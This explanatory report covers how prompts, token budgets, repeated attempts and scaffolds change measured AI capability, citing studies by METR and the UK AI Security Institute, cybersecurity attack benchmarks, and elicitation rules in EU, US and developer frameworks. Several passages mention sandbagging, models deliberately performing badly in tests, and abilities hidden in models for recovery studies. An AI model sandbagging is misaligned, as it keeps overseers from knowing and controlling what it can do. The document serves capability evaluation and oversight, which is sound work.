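In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain zero-shot prompt, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with the full Medprompt method. On 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, the two scores were 98.2% and 92.7%. Those questions became public after the model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain that result.

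They then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview separately:

- **Worked examples** clearly lowered its accuracy on MedQA. On other benchmarks the effect was mixed, and on average it was negative.
- **A more detailed description of the task** helped slightly.
- **Voting with shuffled options** helped on every benchmark.

An evaluator who reused GPT-4's five-example prompt would therefore have underestimated o1-preview's capability. The model already reasoned without being prompted to, so the examples were less useful, and Nori and colleagues suggest the examples may have confused the model.

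Wording could still change how long the model reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer. Another told the model to take its time and ended, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." The second prompt produced more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with the token count. A prompt can change how much computation a reasoning model uses even when the evaluator leaves the budget unchanged.

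GPT-4o with a few examples scored 88% on MedQA and cost about $5 to run on all the questions. GPT-4o with Medprompt scored 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with five votes scored 96% for about $500. Some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers, so there may have been little room to improve on 96%.

### One character between the examples

Much smaller changes to a prompt can also move scores. A few-shot prompt needs something to separate one example from the next, such as a line break or a comma. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators on MMLU and changed nothing else. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, with five of them:

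| Model | Line break | ! | # | & | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0 | 60.2 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 65.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.1 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 61.0 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 33.0 |

The best and worst of the 30 separators differed by 16 to 29 points for the four open-weight models. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 2 points on a test this long.

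For GPT-4o, the difference was 45.6 points, but this figure is less reliable. Su and colleagues had to extract GPT-4o's answers from its written replies, and they replaced the standard extraction program because it often failed. The new program may also have missed answers. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, far below its other scores, which range from 61.0% to 78.6%.

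Su and colleagues conclude that changing the separator can put any model in first place. Their full results support this for the three small models only if each model can have a different separator. When all three use the same one, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma with five, and Llama-3.1-8B with none. An evaluator who wanted Llama to rank first could use line breaks for Llama (52.0%) and number signs for the other two models (49.2% and 41.5%).

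Telling the models which separator to expect raised Qwen's average over the 30 separators from 49.7% to 63.9%, but raised the averages of the two Llama models by only about 3 points. Some models are less sensitive to the separator. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary instruction data, it scored between 57.0% and 58.1% with every separator. The effect also depends on the benchmark. Qwen's scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by less than 2 points.

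An earlier paper, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), found even larger effects. Changing the format of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning produced differences of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not remove the problem. A format that worked well for one model was only slightly more likely than average to work well for another. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one model better than the others. Testing each model with several formats would show whether one model's lead depends on the format.

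### Choosing the best prompt on the test

Trying several prompts and reporting the best score can cause the opposite error, overstating what the model can do. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model's true accuracy is 70% with each of ten equally good prompts. A single score will typically differ from 70% by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, through luck alone. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 times this amount above the true value:

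70 + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77.

The evaluator would report a gain of 7 points from prompts that make no difference. With 50 prompts, the best score would average about 80%. With 14,000 questions, as on MMLU, ten prompts would add only about 0.6 points.

In practice, all ten prompts use the same questions, which makes the error smaller. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that. Picking the highest exploits only the differences between prompts. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

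| Correlation between the prompts' scores | Expected best of ten (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 72 |
| 1 (every prompt gets the same questions right) | 70 |

Bay and Yearick estimated correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for repeated attempts with one prompt. If attempts with different prompts are similarly correlated, the inflation in this example would be about 5 points.

Evaluators can remove this inflation by scoring the winning prompt on a *held-out set*, which contains questions that nobody used to choose it. In the example, the prompt would average 70% on the new questions, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. A prompt that really is better keeps its advantage. This works only if the evaluator doesn't choose another prompt after seeing the held-out score, since those questions would then become part of the selection. The result is still uncertain, with a 95% margin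 of error of about ±9 points for 100 held-out questions.

For Medprompt, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each medical dataset until they had finished designing the method. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest, so there is no sign that they had fitted the prompt to the questions used during design. They note that they used one method for every dataset, while Google's earlier Med-PaLM studies tried several and reported the best one for each. Unless the Med-PaLM researchers chose the best methods using separate questions, that selection somewhat inflated their scores.

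### Labels in developers' comparison tables

Developers still publish tables that compare their new model with its rivals, but the columns can now differ in several settings that matter, including the number of attempts, reasoning effort and tools.

Google's notes for its 2025 and 2026 models show how much detail score labels can give. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, from 2025, explains that where its table gives two scores for a Grok model, the higher one comes from a vote over 64 answers. The scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used reasoning budgets of 64,000 tokens on some benchmarks, 32,000 or 16,000 on others, and no extended reasoning on the rest, because Google used whatever results were available. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, each developer used its own scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools and take many steps. Google's scaffold made several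 attempts and had the model choose among them, so the final score counts one submission per task but took more computation than a single attempt.

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) uses two measures for science benchmarks. On a set of condensed matter physics problems, Google ran every model itself and reported pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts) for all of them, so those scores are at least comparable with each other. On the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, it averaged the scores of eight runs. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would score about 50% by averaging and 99.6% by pass@8.

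Google DeepMind's late-2026 table comparing Gemini 4 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic gives less detail about method. It covers 17 benchmarks, and for six of them a notes column names a subset of the tasks or a unit of measurement. The table does not give the reasoning effort, tools or number of attempts for any model. Some of the leads are very small. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 9.6% on SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark, compared with 9.5% for GPT-6 Astra. On the Vals Index, a general measure of capability, Carbon scores 70.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 70.2%. In tests by Preet and colleagues, built-in reasoning added 12.7 points to GPT-5.4's score, so a different reasoning setting could easily reverse either lead.

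## Agents with larger budgets: the METR and AI Security Institute experiments

Budgets and tools matter a great deal for *agents*, models that work on a task over many steps. The scaffold carries out each action the model chooses, such as running a command or editing a file, and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches its *token budget*, the maximum number of tokens it may read and write on one task.

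### Training, prompts and tools in 2024

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, published an experiment on how much an agent can improve without a new underlying model. The experiment used 195 tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game, and answering science questions with a web browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

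The original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR then kept that version fixed and improved the scaffold in three stages:

1. The model called its tools through OpenAI's chat format instead of typing commands as plain text.
2. It got better prompts and extra tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images.
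3. At every step, it wrote eight possible actions, and a second model chose the best. This second model was a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

All three together raised the score from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the margin on the difference is about 8.5 points (√(6² + 6²)), so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points.

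OpenAI's further training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. Testing the original GPT-4 with a simple scaffold would have left an elicitation gap of at least 33 points, compared with about 8 for the June 2023 version. A poor scaffold can also lower a score. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than the simple scaffold with the same model.

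METR gives reasons why these gains may be overstated. It picked tasks that it expected to be neither trivial nor impossible for these agents, and for some groups of tasks it first checked that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one. Selecting tasks this way tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, so the 5% may understate that model's ability.

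The measured gains may also be too low. Few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, which might be easier to improve because OpenAI's training may have developed them less. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get from a model whose developer has already trained it well for such work, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

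More tokens would not have helped the agents much, because their success rates had levelled off before 500,000 tokens. Experiments with newer models gave a very different result.

### Gains measured in training compute

METR judged the size of a gain by comparing it with a change of model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure. A method's *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to improve the score by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

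1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the same model's score with the method.
3. Estimate the amount C′ that a model would need in training to reach that higher score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% with a bare question and 52% with a step-by-step prompt. If a similar model trained with five times as much compute would score 52% with the bare question, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

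Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results. These are some of their estimates:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A few worked examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
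| A trained checker that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | No change |

Most of the estimates are lower bounds, because the published results rarely included a model of exactly the right size for comparison. For instance, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain is more than 20. There was not enough data to estimate the gain from tree of thoughts.

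A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 isn't as useful as 20 times more training, because extra training improves a model on almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with calculations. The figure also leaves out the cost of each answer. Picking from 100 solutions may be worth the cost for someone with one important problem, but a company that answers millions of questions would pay 200 times as much for each one. Davidson and colleagues do not have high confidence in the individual estimates, but think that together they show the typical size of such gains.

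Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss, and it usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them. Prompts recovered the abilities needed for multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered a coding ability hidden by the method that most resisted elicitation.

### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

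McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), kept the scaffold simple and varied the budget. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same scaffold and a high reasoning setting.

The models could run code on three of the five main benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks done at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. They had no tools on the other two, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

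McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The first, which was run on ten models, consists of 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The second, *The Last Ones*, was run on five models and is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens for each attempt at Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for The Last Ones. These totals include everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its history at every step. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step.

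A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the smallest limit among the models tested was 200,000 tokens. So when the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier steps, a technique called *compaction*. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The scaffold ended the attempt if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

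Each model attempted each task in the main benchmarks ten times. In five attempts, the only reply to a submission was "Your answer has been saved". In the other five, the model got oracle feedback, and the attempt ended once it submitted a fully correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the number of points scored.

### The cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues could measure the effect of many budgets from one set of long attempts. For each attempt i, they recorded its best score sᵢ and the number of tokens κᵢ used when it first reached that score. The success curve at a budget of t tokens is

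S(t) = (1/N) × (the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with κᵢ ≤ t),

where N is the number of attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds in three of them, after 0.2, 0.8 and 3 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 0.2 million tokens, 40% at 0.8 million and 60% at 3 million, and stays there up to the limit.

The curve cannot fall, because a later mistake does not cancel an earlier success. It also rests on the assumption that the model would work the same way under a tighter limit, although an agent that knows it has few tokens left might hurry. METR had drawn similar curves in 2024 without telling its agents their limits.

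McFadyen and colleagues compared their largest budgets with typical ones from published evaluations. The last column below converts each gain to a common scale by dividing it by log₁₀ of the increase in budget:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
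| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Performance on TerminalBench improved only slightly with a larger budget because the budget rose by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the improvement was almost as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

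On HealthBench, the models hardly used the larger budget, because at least 99.5% of attempts ended when the model kept giving the same answer. The result doesn't show what the models could do if a different scaffold kept them working.

### Two figures for software tasks

AISI later described these experiments in a post for a wider audience, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. That seems to contradict the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table.

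The main difference is the starting point from which the gain is measured. Public TerminalBench evaluations limit the time per task, and McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to a range of about 1 to 7.3 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations limit the number of steps, which gave a range of 0.5 to 16 million tokens. For both, they measured the gain from the top of the range, and most of the improvement after 1 million tokens had already happened by that point.

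The post's percentages also appear to be relative increases. Its figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks can't mean 22 percentage points, because FrontierMath gained only 11.7 points between 1 and 10 million tokens and Humanity's Last Exam gained 11.9 over its whole range. The average FrontierMath score rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. For TerminalBench, which ended at 65.7%, a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

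For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is probably closer to normal practice. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. A public evaluation would therefore stop the agent much earlier on most tasks, and a larger budget would add more than 1.3 points.

### Repeated submissions and feedback

Much of the improvement came from letting models submit more than one answer. The table shows how many points were gained by counting any correct submission instead of only the first:

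| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Oracle feedback significantly raised the final success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. One likely reason for the large effect on Humanity's Last Exam is that the models had no tools for checking their work. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they could run code and find some mistakes themselves.

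The number of submissions needed for 90% of the gain also varied, from three on FrontierMath and HealthBench to 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, where most were short answers in quick succession. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing, but a model can still work through a list of plausible answers if it gets feedback that its last one was wrong.

Scores were mostly lower when only the first or only the last submission counted, and the two rules can give very different results. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting only the last submission did not lower the score, but counting only the first would have lowered the no-feedback score by 12.7 points. A small trial suggested that having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

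Repeated submissions could also raise scores if the marker sometimes accepted wrong answers. To rule this out, McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-mark 2,374 submissions to Humanity's Last Exam. The original marker, GPT-4o-mini, had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. The scores on this benchmark are therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

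### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt (*serial* spending) or divide them among several independent ones (*parallel* spending). At the largest budgets, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on average on all five benchmarks, if any correct attempt counts:

| Benchmark | Advantage of ten attempts (points) | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one (tokens) |
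|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

Below these budgets, each of the ten attempts is too short. For example, splitting a million tokens across ten attempts at a FrontierMath problem leaves 100,000 for each, and one attempt with the full million does better. A HealthBench answer needs only a few thousand tokens, so splitting the budget does little harm.

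These scores are a form of pass@k, so the 28-point advantage on HealthBench is much less useful in practice. Doctors wrote the marking criteria for each conversation, and an ordinary user has no such criteria for picking the best answer.

### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model could score higher at a large budget because it solves tasks that older models never could, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and *efficiency* is how many tokens it writes before it solves them.

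They fitted a statistical model to the results for each benchmark. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest model on tasks of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
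| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

The FrontierMath figures are very uncertain because they come from only twelve problems. Reach improved on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, it improved most on the harder tasks.

Harder tasks often need more tokens, so a low limit can hide part of a newer model's advantage. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. An evaluation capped at those smaller budgets would have underestimated the later models' improvement over these two. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

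All these results come from one general-purpose scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues treat them as a lower bound, because a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark, or a search guided by a good checker, could raise scores.

### The cost of a successful attack

The clearest evidence on very large budgets comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, which gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

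Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, raising the score by another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

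Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. A full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

Irregular proposed measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The following numbers are invented:

| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate (%) | Cost per success |
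|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | 2 | $50 |
| 10 million | $4 | 20 | $20 |
| 50 million | $12 | 30 | $40 |

As the limit on each attempt increases, the cost per success first falls and then rises. It is high at very low limits because almost every attempt fails, and it rises again at very high limits because much of the money is spent on attempts that went wrong long before they ended. AISI found this pattern in its own data and suggests using the limit with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending.

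But the cheapest token limit doesn't give the highest measured capability. In the invented example, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would miss a third of the tasks the model can solve with 50 million. Someone planning an attack might be willing to pay $40 for a success, so a safety evaluation needs the larger budget.

AISI cautions that these results cover only cybersecurity tasks, and that METR's work suggests the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. It also cautions that the experiments can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the gains.

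### Time horizons at different budgets

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* as the length of task that an agent would complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

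To estimate a horizon, evaluators collect tasks with known human completion times and fit a curve that falls from 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. A common form is

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β),

where T is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If H is eight hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

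These figures are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A small token budget lowers the estimated horizon because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, and this happens most often on long tasks. AISI calculated 80% horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks at two budgets:

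| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A report could present either column as the length of cyber task that current models can reliably complete, although the estimates differ by a factor of seven.

The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had previously estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6), though this is only an illustration because the earlier estimate covered a longer period.

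AISI also compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly (a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0).

If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large would make the horizon at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so agents must also fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as making a mistake and not recovering from it. However, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token limit would have made success impossible however capable the model was.

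By AISI's rule of thumb, which is only rough, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. If token use scales with task length with an exponent of at most 1.0, an hour-long task should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many.

Before publishing a model's time horizon, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It makes six attempts at each task, with limits on tokens and time, and chooses the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. But a large budget cannot make up for having too few long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes the capabilities that matter for AI research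 as increasingly hard to measure.

### Budgets larger than those used in training

How far an evaluator needs to raise the budget depends partly on how the developer trained the model. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from more computation during use.

A reasoning model trained on tasks for which it writes at most 100,000 tokens may improve with longer reasoning up to about that length and then stop. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved like this. Another model with the same training might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this improvement beyond the training length *compute extrapolation*, and thinks that developers began to master it only in the past year and perhaps only for some kinds of task.

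A single very long task in training should not change the classification, because the model would learn little from it. Tillman therefore sets the reference point N so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates:

- **The ceiling** is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. If a model improves up to 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.
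- **The slope** compares the improvement beyond N with what the trend below N would predict. If the trend predicts 10 more points at ten times N and the model gains 6, the slope there is 0.6.

The cybersecurity results fit this account. AISI reports that many models used to stop improving early, and that frontier models began to make good use of much larger budgets around November 2025. But these results would also appear if developers had started training on longer tasks, which would raise N itself. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because developers don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training.

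An evaluator who knows N can stop raising the budget there and miss little if the model can't extrapolate. If it can, the evaluator has to keep raising the budget until the success curve flattens or the money runs out. AISI notes that on Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

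## How evaluators and developers report elicitation

A reader can compare two scores only if both evaluators reported the prompts and budgets they used. Developers often omit these and other important settings, and they publish scores in model cards, blog posts and leaderboards with incompatible formats. Governments and developers have begun to set out what evaluators should try and what they should disclose, mostly in non-binding documents.

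### The AI Security Institute's checklist

The AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation checklist so that its own teams, which test models for risks such as cyberattacks and criminal misuse, would run experiments the same way. Researchers establish a baseline score, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They keep development data separate from test data. They also look for and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help, including step-by-step reasoning.

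AISI's researchers report both positive and negative results in a consistent format. This saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments. It would also help outside readers, because a top score is weaker evidence if it was the best of fifty methods tried. The checklist is an internal standard. AISI encourages other evaluators to make elicitation a core part of their work, but it can't require them to.

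The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five benchmark questions for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings, and a separate 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 100 questions, this would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. If the model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about ±20 points, too wide to detect most gains from prompting. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

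The International Network's voluntary guide also asks evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it and what effect it had, even for settings they discard. It also asks them to report the reasoning effort, the company serving the model, whether safeguards were on, how they combined repeated attempts, and the uncertainty of the result. The guide describes *preregistration* as best practice, which means that evaluators agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work with the model.

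### US guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March, and the International Network's guide was still citing the draft in July.

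The draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The International Network, which builds on the draft, says three principles should guide the choice of protocol: comparability between models, similarity to real use, and control of costs. These principles often conflict. Giving two models the same prompt makes the procedure uniform, but the models' users may write quite different prompts, and testing each model with several prompts costs more.

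### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the most demanding written requirements for elicitation. It covers general-purpose AI models, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable ones and deals with risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies that sign the Code agree to use elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. They must minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deliberately performs badly in tests (*sandbagging*). Suitable methods listed in the Code include changing the amount of computation, adding tools and fine-tuning.

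The Code also requires evaluators' elicitation to be at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model. Evaluators have to test the model with tools and scaffolds like those in the products it will be used in. They need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores, but the Code doesn't prescribe a number of prompts or tokens. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

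Before selling a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains how it elicited the model's abilities, how it scored the results and how the scores differ between settings. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

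Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but the EU's AI Act is law. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's drafters said they had assumed that the safety obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

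### What leading developers promise and report

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment and during development. OpenAI combines automated tests that it can run often with occasional deeper investigations that check them. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, but notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. Under the framework, which is company policy, an internal safety group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions.

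Anthropic likewise describes its framework as voluntary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, states that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic instead argues for its overall assessment of the risk in Risk Reports. It publishes these with some redactions, and the trust that helps govern the company can request an external review. This lets Anthropic adopt new elicitation methods without rewriting its policy, but outsiders have no fixed list of tests to hold it to.

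For Google DeepMind, there is evidence of what the company did with one model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with what the EU Code requires. Only three had reported any:

| Developer and model | Attempts and budgets | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on long virology questions, flexible token limits in cyber tests | Tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after failures, a version trained not to refuse |
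| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts on cyber tasks | Tools, scaffolds, prompts, a version trained not to refuse |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tasks, 50 retries in tests of deception | Tools, scaffolds, conversations with several turns |

For AI research tasks, Google DeepMind reported either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both options total about 32 hours, so more attempts means less time for each.

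Differences in the number of attempts alone could make such results impossible to compare. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a task at least once 41% of the time with five attempts, 72% with twelve and 99% with fifty. OpenAI's report also did not specify which evaluations used some of its methods, including scaffolds and further training.

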